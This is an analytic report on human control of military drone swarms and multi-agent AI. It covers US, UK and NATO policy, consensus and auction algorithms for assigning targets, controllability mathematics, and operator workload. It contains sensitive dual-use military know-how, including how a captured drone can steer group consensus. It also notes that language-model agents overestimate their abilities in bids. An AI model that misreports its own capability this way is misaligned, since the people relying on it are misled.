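The British counterpart is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies to all the ministry's AI, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so the definition of a weapon matters less. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires clear human responsibility for each system and defined means of control throughout its life. Organisations within the ministry must also appoint senior officers for responsible AI. For weapons, the 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in identifying, selecting and attacking targets, which is about as open to interpretation as the American wording.

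NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The governability principle is worded similarly to the Pentagon's and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO has no equivalent of the American senior review and leaves weapons approval to its members.

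The British and NATO principles call for a responsible human but do not limit responsibility to one person. If five of the ten drones belong to an ally, each country can satisfy the principles by naming a responsible officer. The two officers can still disagree about whether to recall the swarm, and the countries need a command agreement to settle that.

### From rules to design

The table below turns the main rules into features an engineer could build. Some entries are inferences. For instance, the directive doesn't explicitly require a weapon to log each decision, but auditors could hardly reconstruct a strike by three machines without logs.

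| Rule | Design requirement | Effect on a distributed design |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09: in a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets | A record of the selected target, which the machines cannot widen | Leaves alone the choice of which machine does what |
| Directive 3000.09: senior review if the weapon selects targets | Evidence for two rounds of approval | Burdens the distributed selection of targets, except in the exempt uses |
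| Directive 3000.09: limits of time and area | A boundary and a deadline in every machine, and a rule to stop or ask | Burdens it lightly; group totals, such as a maximum number of strikes, are a heavier burden |
| Directive 3000.09: procedures for deactivation | A stop command for the whole group, and a display of which machines have obeyed | Burdens |
| Directive 3000.09: auditable technology and data | Logs from every machine, with synchronised clocks | Burdens |
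| Directive 3000.09: analysis of emergent behaviour | Trials of the whole group as well as of single machines | Burdens |
| NSPM-11: chain of command | A named human authoriser | Forbids software that grants itself authority; leaves task-sharing alone |
| NSPM-11: controllability | Monitoring of the group's results, and a way to correct them | Burdens |
| JSP 936 and NATO: human responsibility | A named person responsible for the system | Leaves alone |

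Most of these burdens also apply to a centrally computed system, but they are lighter. A single planning program can keep one log, and operators can send a stop command to one place. With ten drones that negotiate with each other, engineers have to collect ten logs and confirm that all ten drones have stopped. None of the rules restricts where the calculations run, so a designer who finds the burden too heavy can move some decisions back to a central program and keep the rest distributed.

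### Does the definition cover the software?

The lorry case shows a weakness in the directive. Together, the scout drone, the allocation program and the armed drone select and engage targets with no further human input, which is what the directive means by an autonomous weapon. Yet considered separately, none of them clearly needs senior review. The directive exempts unarmed platforms such as the scout drone, and the allocation program carries no weapon either. The armed drone attacks whatever target the program sends it, so on its own it doesn't select targets and isn't autonomous. It isn't semi-autonomous either, because no operator selected the lorry.

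The directive is better read as treating the three machines together as one weapon system, because it uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. But the directive doesn't specify how this applies to a network, and a programme office that buys the machines from three suppliers may find it convenient to consider them separately.

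*Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, proposes changing the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The directive's test is whether something selects and engages targets without an operator, regardless of what it is made of, but people still picture a munition. Software that sits above the drones now combines sensor data, assigns targets and can determine what to strike and when, and Bondar and Mande expect it soon to do this without a person in the loop. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without a human operator, whether it sits inside a munition or runs as software that directs the force.

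Bondar and Mande also appeal to NSPM-11, which treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires controllability of AI systems themselves. They argue that if the directive covers only the munition, the layer that makes the lethal decision falls outside the assurance rules. Their practical evidence comes from Ukraine, where they say drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A strike by a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, still takes three to six people. Armies therefore have a reason to automate that work, and much of the automation will be in software that coordinates many drones. Bondar and Mande also urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy immediately.

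Bondar and Mande are right about where decisions are moving, but the word "agent" doesn't suit distributed systems. In the lorry case, no single agent both selects and engages the target. They also suggest including any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the scout, but it might also cover a weather model or a program that schedules fuel deliveries. It would be simpler to keep the term "weapon system" and state that all components that together select and engage a target count as one system, whoever supplied them.

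Tan thinks the existing definitions need clarifying more than replacing. One reason is that armies often don't let a weapon do everything it can. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But in 2023 its chief executive described an operator making the final call on each engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in practice. A definition based only on technical capacity would leave out that procedure, though an army can drop a procedure much faster than it can redesign a drone.

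Tan's best example is a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The commander selected a specific target group, but it no longer exists as a group. If the drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it, they arguably break the link to the commander's judgment, and it becomes unclear whether she would bear command responsibility for an unlawful strike. Tan asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bounded a target group must be.

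This seems a more urgent problem for distributed systems than the choice between "agent" and "weapon system". Drones that share tracking data might be able to follow each tank as the formation breaks up, in which case the commander's selection still applies. But if they lose sight of the tanks and later find similar ones, they are choosing new targets. A revised directive could require the commander to select targets again whenever tracking lapses for longer than a set time, and engineers could build that requirement into the drones.

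The directive allows offensive, fully autonomous weapons if senior officials review and approve them. Tan goes further than the text in one place, reading it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any such weapon.

The two articles agree more than their titles suggest, since Tan also wants the update to cover AI that plans operations or advises commanders before anyone aims a weapon. Task & Purpose reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, draws the line between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is clear for a program that offers a commander three options. It is less clear for the allocation program, which seems only to pass on a position but, with nobody checking, determined that the lorry would be hit.

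### Targeting doctrine and the 2027 defence bill

A separate document, the joint doctrine on targeting, describes how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the text and described it in June, in a report that NDTV reprinted as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future contrasts today's practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

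The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement doesn't necessarily contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. The practice the Pentagon describes is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous target selection after review.

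The directive's approval process still applies under the doctrine. A weapon that starts an attack while a person watches is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it needs senior review unless it is defensive or otherwise exempt. The doctrine may have a larger effect on what commanders expect. If the lieutenant moves from in the loop to on the loop, the major keeps the same authority but depends on the lieutenant to notice problems in time.

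Congress could make parts of this binding. The directive is department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself, while a statute would last until Congress changed it. A Senate panel had approved rules by July 2026, according to the headline of Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but they have no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Such rules usually pass as part of the defence authorisation bill, and the 2027 bill still seemed unsettled in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described the bill's support for a new Autonomous Warfare Command as doubtful. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the command on 30 September to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across the forces, according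 to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon hopes to establish it by October 2027.

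## How can a group of machines decide without a central controller?

A group of machines can make a decision without a central controller if every machine applies the same rule to the information it receives from the others. The rule can be short. Whether the group reaches a decision, and how good that decision is, depends largely on which machines can communicate with each other.

### Four ways to coordinate a swarm

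Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, described four models of swarm coordination in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), ordered from most to least centralised.

In centralised control, each drone sends its information to one planner, which gives every drone its own task. In an extreme case, the 2018 Winter Olympics light show, an outside computer commanded each of 1,218 drones, and the drones decided nothing (*Swarm Robotics*, United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2020). The planner can also be one of the drones. Shooting it down could cripple the group, so designers may set an order of succession, for example by having the surviving drone with the lowest tail number take over.

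Hierarchical control puts squad leaders between the top and the individual drones. In coordination by consensus, the drones exchange messages and vote or hold an auction until they settle on an answer. In emergent coordination, each drone watches the others and reacts without needing messages, like a starling in a flock. Scharre's example, from an interview with Roght (2017), *How to Manage a Swarm*, is a group that spreads out and covers an area because no drone gets too close to the others or too far away.

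| Model | Bandwidth | Speed | What the commander has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | High: all data goes to one planner and all tasks come back | Finds a good plan quickly, but reacts slowly to local surprises | The planner and the links to it |
| Hierarchical | Moderate: much of the traffic stays within a squad | Fast within a squad, but orders take longer to reach everyone as the group grows | Every squad leader |
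| Consensus | Low: short messages between neighbours | Needs several rounds of messages | The shared rule, and the accuracy of every drone's messages |
| Emergent | None, if the drones only watch each other | Reacts at once, but may need many attempts to find a good solution | Trials of the whole group, since one drone's design reveals little about it |

The trust column is an inference from how each model fails. The rest of the table follows Scharre and UNIDIR, whose comparisons rest on expert judgement rather than measurements. Scharre means two different things by speed. A central planner usually reaches a good plan sooner, but a drone can dodge a missile faster if it doesn't have to ask anyone first.

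Real systems can mix the models. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use a central planner while it has the bandwidth and fall back on local decisions when it doesn't. UNIDIR gives the example of a swarm that shares data by consensus but follows a leader's route.

### Agreement by averaging

Suppose three drones have each estimated how far along a road a launcher is. A puts it at 2 km, B at 4 km and C at 12 km. A and C are out of range of each other, but both can talk to B. They can agree on one figure if each repeatedly moves its own estimate part of the way toward its neighbours' estimates:

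$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}\,\bigl(x_j(k) - x_i(k)\bigr)$$

In this formula, $x_i(k)$ is drone $i$'s estimate after $k$ rounds, $N_i$ is the set of neighbours it hears from, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it gives to neighbour $j$, which is 1 for every link in this example. The step size $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly a drone adjusts its estimate each round. With $\varepsilon = 1/4$, the estimates go from 2, 4 and 12 to 2.5, 5.5 and 10, and then to about 3.3, 5.9 and 8.9. After ten rounds all three are within 0.3 km of 6, the average of the original estimates, even though A and C have never exchanged a message.

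The machines end up at the average because whenever two linked machines adjust their estimates, one estimate rises by as much as the other falls, so the total stays at 18.

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, give conditions under which the rule leads to agreement from any starting values. The network must be strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from every drone to every other, through relays if necessary. The step size must be above zero and below $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the largest total weight that any drone gives its neighbours. B has two neighbours here, so the step must be below one half. Without this upper limit, the drones might never agree. With only two drones and a step of 1, for example, each adopts the other's number, so they keep swapping numbers forever.

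Those conditions guarantee agreement, but not necessarily on the average. To reach the average, the total weight each drone gives to others must equal the total weight others give to it, as it does when every link works equally in both directions. With one-way or unequal links, the group settles on a weighted average in which some drones count for more.

How fast the machines agree depends on the pattern of links. Each round multiplies the remaining disagreement by at most $1 - \varepsilon\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the network's algebraic connectivity, which engineers calculate from the links. $\lambda_2$ equals 1 for the three drones in a line, so at least a quarter of the disagreement disappears each round. In a network of 1,000 machines with ten links each, replacing some links between near neighbours with random long-distance ones can make $\lambda_2$ more than 1,500 times larger,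 according to Olfati-Saber and colleagues. A few long-range radios may therefore speed up agreement in a large swarm more than many short-range ones.

Drones can use the same rule to hold a formation. Each one compares its distance from a neighbour with the planned spacing and moves to reduce the difference.

The rule has a weakness because it has no check for false messages. If C's sensor sticks at 12 km and C never adjusts, A and B will gradually move to 12. An engineer can use this to steer the group by fixing one station's value, which the others then adopt. An enemy who captures a drone can do the same. If A sticks at 2 while C sticks at 12, B ends up at 7 and the group never agrees.

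Chebotarev's *Comments on "Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems"* (2010) corrected a supporting lemma in the 2007 article and pointed to earlier results that cover networks of any shape. In effect, these results depend on how many clusters of machines receive no information from outside their own cluster. If there is exactly one such cluster and the step is small enough, the whole group agrees from any starting point. A drone that never changes its value counts as one cluster, and two such drones count as two. A network that has split in half also counts as two. If C loses contact in the original example, A and B agree on 3 km, C stays at 12, and the arithmetic gives neither side any sign that something is wrong.

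### An auction without an auctioneer

Averaging works for positions, headings and clocks, but not for deciding which drone goes to a target, because a choice between drones has no average. Engineers often use auctions to make that choice.

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents two algorithms that let drones divide tasks among themselves without a central controller. In the consensus-based auction algorithm, each drone takes at most one task. The consensus-based bundle algorithm extends the method so that each drone can take several. The one-task version is enough to show how both work.

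Three drones, all in contact with each other, have two targets to divide among themselves. Each drone scores each target, perhaps using its distance from the target, its fuel and its payload. A higher score is better.

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 9 | 8 |
| Drone B | 8 | 3 |
| Drone C | 2 | 4 |

Every drone keeps a list of the highest bid it knows of for each target and which drone made it. A drone without a task finds the targets where its score would beat the highest known bid and bids on the one where its score is highest. Then the drones exchange lists and keep the higher bid for each target. This exchange is also a form of consensus, except that the drones converge on the maximum instead of the average. A drone that discovers a higher bid on its target gives the target up and bids again.

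A opens by bidding 9 on X, B bids 8 on X and C bids 4 on Y. After they exchange lists, B gives up X because A bid more. B's bid of 3 on Y would not beat C's 4, so B gets no task. No further bid can change the result, so A takes X and C takes Y, for a total of 13.

The best plan sends B to X and A to Y, for a total of 16. Compared with the auction's result, A would lose one point and C would lose its four, but B would gain eight. No drone makes that comparison. A keeps the target that gives it the highest score, and the rule doesn't require it to switch when that would raise the group's total. A central planner with all the scores could check the six ways of sending two different drones to the two targets and find the best one immediately.

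Choi and colleagues prove that their auctions reach a conflict-free assignment, in which no two drones hold the same target, and that its total score is at least half of the best possible. The bound is easy to show when each drone takes one target. Each pairing the auction chooses can block at most two pairings in the best plan, one with the same drone and one with the same target. The chosen pairing scores at least as much as either of these, because otherwise the higher-scoring one would have won. In the example, A's claim on X blocks A from going to Y and B from going to X. Those two pairings are worth 8 each, so their total of 16 is less than twice the 9 that A scores at X.

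The example reaches about 81 percent of the best total, which is above the guarantee, but an auction can also end up close to half. If A scored X at 9 and Y at 8.9, B scored X at 8.9, and every other score were zero, the auction's total would be 9 points out of a possible 17.8.

The guarantee holds only if bids can reach every drone, directly or through relays, and scores stay stable long enough for the auction to finish. Scores must also show diminishing returns, meaning that taking one task never makes another more valuable. This condition is always met when each drone takes one task at a fixed score, but it can fail when drones take several. For instance, if two targets are side by side in a distant valley, flying to one makes the other easy to reach and so raises its score.

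The method also has trouble with tasks that need two drones at once. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* extends the bundle algorithm to missions in which the rules of engagement require cooperation, such as one drone tracking a target while another strikes it. The extended algorithm changes the scores to encourage optional cooperation, and the drones drop a task if they can't meet a mandatory requirement. The evidence comes from simulated examples, but it shows that some of a commander's rules can be built into the auction as conditions that no bid can override.

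Some methods guarantee more than one half. *Sample Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Systems* (2019) credits Segui-Gasco and Shin with a decentralised method that gets arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, when scores show diminishing returns and extra tasks never reduce the total. It warns that this method may require too much computation for practical use and proposes a lighter one, in which each machine considers only a random sample of the tasks. *Distributed Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves a bound of at least one half whose exact value depends on how quickly returns diminish. For a commander, the difference between a half and 63 percent probably matters less than whether the scores measure anything she cares about. Choi and colleagues show that the assignment stays free of conflicts even if the drones have inconsistent information about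 the situation, but a drone that has badly misjudged its fuel will still win targets it can't reach.

### What happens when one drone drops out of contact

Now suppose B flies behind a ridge before the bidding starts and can't receive the others' bids. A still bids 9 on X, and C still bids 4 on Y. B bids 8 on X and lists itself as the winner because it has received no higher bid, so A and B both go for X.

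Neither has made a mistake. A and C have no conflict within their group, and B is a group of one. The conflict is between the two groups, which can't detect it because they can't exchange messages. If B regains contact before either drone arrives, the lists merge, and B learns of A's 9 and gives up X.

Two drones go for the same target no matter which of the three loses contact. If A is behind the ridge, it takes X while B and C agree that B should take X. If C is cut off, it claims Y while A takes X, and B claims Y for 3 points because it receives no rival bid.

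On a search mission this wastes some fuel. It matters more when the major has limited the total number of strikes. Engineers could forbid a drone that has lost contact from taking any target, but then X might go untouched if A had crashed and only B could reach it. They could also reserve X for A and Y for C before takeoff, but that gives up the flexibility that made them want an auction. Because B can't tell whether A has crashed or only lost contact, no bidding rule can guarantee that exactly one drone goes. Somebody has to choose, preferably before launch, whether to risk sending no drone or more than one. Losing the link to the commander is a separate problem, because the drones may still be able to communicate with each other.

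### Groups of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that can plan steps and use tools. Groups of these agents also divide up work and reach joint answers, but mostly by sending each other text. A message such as "the vehicle near the bridge looks like the priority" is much more open to interpretation than a bid of 9, which means the same thing to every drone in the auction. An agent may also respond differently to the same message on another day.

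*InconLens* (2026) lists four common architectures: hierarchical, centralised, decentralised and those with a shared pool of messages. In a centralised architecture, an orchestrator divides the work, checks progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes this orchestrator as having "global decision authority", though in military terms that authority covers only tactical choices.

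*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) argues that central orchestration suits work in which people take part. The planner lists the subtasks and their order before anything runs, and the worker agents act only when it calls on them, so a person has one plan to read and correct. The disadvantage, as with drones, is that the whole system depends on one controller. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examines failures in four kinds of work, including research and programming, and argues that these systems are fragile mainly because the orchestrator breaks down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a supervising agent for well-defined work by small teams of three to five agents.

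Without an orchestrator, the agents can debate. Each reads the others' answers, revises its own and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Debate resembles the averaging rule because every agent responds to its neighbours, but it has no step size to set and no measure of disagreement that is guaranteed to shrink. A persuasive agent with a wrong answer may pull the others towards it, much as the drone with the stuck sensor did.

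The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, which covers independent agents that never communicate, orchestrated groups and debating groups. *SPD-RAG* (2026) summarises the results. Kim and colleagues tested 180 configurations and found that central coordination improved performance by 80.9 percent on tasks that agents could work on in parallel. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under central coordination.

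Those two multiples are hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues define two amplification factors. One is a group's error rate divided by a single agent's. Since an error rate can't exceed 100 percent, this factor could reach 17.2 only if the single agent failed on fewer than 6 percent of tasks. The other estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause, and the published multiples may refer to that one. Under either definition, the comparison favours having something that checks the agents' work, but it doesn't show that the checker has to be a central orchestrator.

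*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, September 2026) describes a decentralised system that connected thousands of agents, which find each other and form a small team for each task. In the paper's own tests, the system matched the best existing accuracy on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several documents, at up to eight times the efficiency. It also completed every task when the experimenters introduced faults that stopped other systems. These results are impressive, but answering trivia questions is a very different task from assigning targets. The agents also belong to separate administrators, and each deals only with agents it has an established reason to trust. An army that copied this arrangement across an alliance would have distributed authority as well as tactical decisions.

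None of these results provides a guarantee like the one for the drone auction. Kim and colleagues and the PANDA experiments measured performance on particular tasks, and performance on a new task could be much worse. If language models bid in a conventional auction, the software would still prevent two agents in contact with each other from holding the same task, but the bids might be unreliable. Each agent has to estimate how well it would do a job, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that language models often overestimate their abilities. It suggests basing bids partly on each agent's past success with similar work.

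If one of the three drones is overconfident, the group can choose a worse plan. Suppose C bids 9.5 on X, although its true score is still 2. C wins X, A moves to Y and B again gets nothing. This plan has the highest total bid, 17.5, but its true value is 10, while the best plan has a true value of 16. The proof still holds, but it applies only to the bids.

### Where was the decision to engage?

Suppose all three drones were in contact during the auction, X and Y are launchers, and A has just fired at X. It isn't obvious where in the process anyone decided to attack.

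In the easiest case UNIDIR describes, a person decides which target to attack and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm selects which drone will attack based on factors such as distance and payload. If the major approved targets X and Y herself, she made the decision to engage them. Both targets get hit under either the auction's plan or the better one, and the plans differ only in which drones attack them.

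That stops being true when there are too few weapons. If A is the only armed drone and has one missile, it attacks X because its score for X is 9 and its score for Y is 8, and Y survives. The major approved both attacks, but a one-point difference in the scores determined which one happened. An engineer may have written the scoring formula a year earlier while thinking about fuel. Directive 3000.09 probably permits this, since the major selected both targets, but she has good reason to ask what goes into the scores.

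If the major approved only a class of targets, "launchers in this area", the auction may include a lorry, Y, that a scout drone has mislabelled as a launcher. C's winning bid of 4 shows only that C scored Y higher than B did, once A had taken X. None of the three drones checks whether Y is a launcher during the bidding, since the major's approval and the scout's label settled that before the auction began. An investigator who looked only at the bids would learn why C was sent rather than another drone, but not why Y was treated as a target.

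The double attack on X, when B was behind the ridge, is harder to trace to a decision. The major had approved X, and both drones followed the rule with the information they had. If she had allowed only one strike, it is unclear when anyone decided to make two.

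## Can one person steer a distributed system?

One person can set the overall aim of a very large group of machines. In 2021 two engineers took turns supervising swarms of about a hundred robots, and they mostly coped. Positioning each machine separately is harder, and can be mathematically impossible if the operator can command only one of them directly. Judging each attack is a separate job, and the work grows with the number of possible targets no matter how well the machines coordinate.

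### What a control engineer means by "controllable"

Unlike the controllability that NSPM-11 requires, formal controllability is a mathematical property, which a system has if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the position of each drone. If the machines respond in proportion to what they sense, engineers can write

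$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ is how fast it changes and $u$ is the operator's input. The matrix $A$ describes how the machines affect themselves and each other, and $B$ records which of them the input reaches directly.

The Kalman rank test, named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, puts these together in one matrix:

$$\mathcal{C} = [\,B \;\; AB \;\; \dots \;\; A^{n-1}B\,]$$

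Here $n$ is the number of values in the state. The first block, $B$, gives the direction in which the input first pushes the state. The next, $AB$, gives the direction in which the machines pass that push on, and later blocks continue the pattern. The system is controllable if the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it contains, equals $n$. If the rank is lower, the operator cannot influence some combination of positions.

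For example, three drones might be in a line along a road. One goes wherever the operator sends it. The other two follow a continuous version of the consensus rule, so each moves toward its neighbours, faster the further away they are. The state is the positions of the two followers, so $n$ is 2.

Suppose the operator commands the drone in the middle. Each follower then has only that drone as a neighbour:

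$$\dot{x}_1 = u - x_1, \qquad \dot{x}_3 = u - x_3, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second column is the first with its sign reversed, so the rank is 1. Both followers receive the same input, so subtracting one equation from the other eliminates $u$, and the gap between the followers closes at a rate that does not depend on $u$. With time in minutes, a gap of 100 metres shrinks to 37 metres after one minute and 14 after two, wherever the operator flies the middle drone.

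Now suppose the operator commands the drone at one end, and the followers are drones 2 and 3:

$$\dot{x}_2 = (u - x_2) + (x_3 - x_2), \qquad \dot{x}_3 = x_2 - x_3, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rank is 2, so the operator can steer both followers. She does this by using the delay along the line. If she flies her drone forward and then sharply back, drone 2 turns round while drone 3 is still further along the road. But she can't hold them there, because drone 3 stops only when it is level with drone 2. Formal controllability means she can bring the followers to any pair of positions at a chosen moment, but it doesn't guarantee that she can keep them there.

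### Symmetry, and what it doesn't show

The operator in the middle can't steer the group to every state because her two followers are interchangeable. Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) proved in *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective* that a single commanded machine can't do so whenever some followers could swap places without changing the pattern of links. A ring with one commanded machine always has this problem, because its two sides mirror each other. If every machine has a link to every other, all the followers are interchangeable, and an operator with ten such drones would have to command nine of them. An operator can steer a line of any length to every state by commanding the machine at one end.

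Extra links can therefore make a group agree faster while taking fine control away from the operator. In the extreme case, the commanded machine has a direct link to every follower and pushes them all equally, so the operator can shift only the group's average position. Rahmani and colleagues show with such a case that a lack of symmetry doesn't guarantee control. They link one commanded machine to all six members of a network in which no two are interchangeable, and the system still fails the test.

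According to *A Tight Lower Bound on the Controllability of Networks with Multiple Leaders* (2012), machines that occupy equivalent places in the network converge to the same value, so the differences between them, which the operator can't control, disappear on their own. A commander who wants the whole group to gather in one place may therefore not mind this lack of control.

The proofs also depend on assumptions that real swarms break. Rahmani and colleagues assume that the links never change and that the commanded machine can move as far and as fast as the mathematics requires. Real drones have a top speed, and they gain and lose neighbours as they fly. The test is also sensitive to tiny differences between followers. In the line with the operator in the middle, the rank rises from 1 to 2 if one follower responds even 1 percent more strongly than the other. No two real drones are exactly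 alike, so this line would usually pass the test, though the operator might need impractically large movements to exploit a 1 percent difference. Most operators can also influence a swarm without moving one of its members, for example by sending a radio message to each drone.

A system can be controllable in one sense but not the other. The operator in the middle fails the rank test, but if she flies her drone home and keeps it there, both followers end up beside it. Rahmani and colleagues proved that this works in any connected network. If she can also see where the followers are, she probably has what NSPM-11 requires, at least for a recall. The operator at the end of the line passes the rank test, but if she can't see the followers, she can't tell when they need correcting. A contractor's proof of formal controllability is therefore little help to an auditor deciding whether the system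 meets the policy.

### How many machines can one person attend to?

Attention runs out long before the mathematics does. The usual estimate is called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can supervise while each still performs acceptably:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long a robot can work well by itself after the operator turns away, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. If each drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before returning to the first, and so can handle seven drones in total.

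The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the drones take turns needing help and that switching between them takes no time. If the operator spends 5 seconds working out what each drone is doing before she gives it an order, the interaction time rises to 15 seconds and the fan-out falls to five. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour that no single number applies to all swarms.

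Fan-out also assumes the operator deals with the robots one at a time, which swarm designers are trying to avoid. Michael Lewis, a human-factors researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, sorts commands by how the operator's effort grows with the size of the group. He borrows the notation computer scientists use for the running time of programs. The examples and numbers below are illustrations.

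| Class | Operator's effort | Example | Ten drones | A hundred drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $O(1)$ | Stays constant | Marking one area for the group to search | 1 order | 1 order |
| $O(n)$ | Grows in proportion to the group | Giving each drone its own destination | 10 orders | 100 orders |
| $O(>n)$ | Grows faster than the group | Checking by hand that no two drones will collide | 45 pairs | 4,950 pairs |

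In slides for a conference talk, Sycara (2016) puts robots that act independently of each other in the middle class. Fan-out fits this class well because each robot adds its own share of work.

Several methods can keep commands in the constant class. Scharre suggests that a commander could tell a swarm to disperse, encircle or evade, or place simulated "pheromones" on the map that attract the drones to targets and repel them from threats. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a system in which the user marks regions of interest on a tablet. Each drone then plans its own movements so that, over time, the group concentrates on those regions. The researchers tested the control method in simulation and on real robots, but had not yet run their planned test of mental workload.

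*Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, provides evidence that the effort can stay constant. In the experiments it covers, when people commanded the group as a whole, they gave about the same number of instructions to swarms of different sizes, and their workload didn't change significantly. Manual control produced the highest workload. But one swarm can belong to different classes at different moments. Ordering a hundred drones to search a valley takes the same effort as ordering ten, but if one gets stuck in a tree, somebody has to deal with that drone individually.

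### When an order comes too early

A swarm may perform better if its operator lets it settle before sending a new order. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this effect "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Supervisors of ordinary robots worry about neglecting them for too long, but a swarm's supervisor can also do harm by intervening too soon.

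The consensus rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a group of drones spread over 1,600 metres is gathering at a single point, and the rule removes half of the remaining difference each minute. The operator then decides she wants a formation 400 metres wide. If she sends the new order immediately, the excess width of 1,200 metres halves each minute, so the group is 1,000 metres wide after one minute, 700 after two and still 475 after four. If she waits, the old order shrinks the group to 800 metres after one minute and 400 after two, and she can send the new order when the drones are already in place. The old order gets them there sooner because its target is further away, and under this rule the drones move faster when they have further to go.

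In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues defined the effect formally, proved that it exists in a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to issue an order. They proposed giving operators this time automatically, since people are not good at estimating it.

People can improve, though. Walker and colleagues had operators guide a swarm to find targets over a delayed communication link. The delay made them worse at the task, but a display that predicted the swarm's movements removed the disadvantage. Operators also took advantage of neglect benevolence in two ways that worked equally well. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to approximate the best time to change a swarm's shape. A display that showed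 the values the machines had to agree on helped.

This result concerns how well or how quickly a group finishes a task, so it gives an officer who sees drones heading for a village no reason to wait for the formation to settle. It matters more for small corrections. An anxious supervisor who keeps adjusting the swarm may slow it down, notice the delay, and adjust it again. Scharre advises training operators in when not to intervene, but that may be hard to follow because armies normally praise officers who step in early.

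### One person and a hundred robots

The best-known field test took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last of six exercises in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which teams sent swarms of small ground and air robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the title question with "Yes!" The robots and software are several years old, but the study is still useful because it followed people supervising real machines for hours, in bad weather, with equipment that kept failing.

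The commander wore a virtual-reality headset inside a building and couldn't see the swarm directly. The commander could start a mission plan that the team had prepared or issue a "tactic", such as inspecting the outside of a building. A central program called the dispatcher turned the tactic into instructions and, if the commander hadn't named particular robots, chose suitable ones nearby. Each robot then planned its own route and tried to get past anything that blocked it. Because the dispatcher assigned many of the tasks, the study supports the idea that one person can supervise a partly centralised system. It provides less evidence about swarms that divide their tasks by auction.

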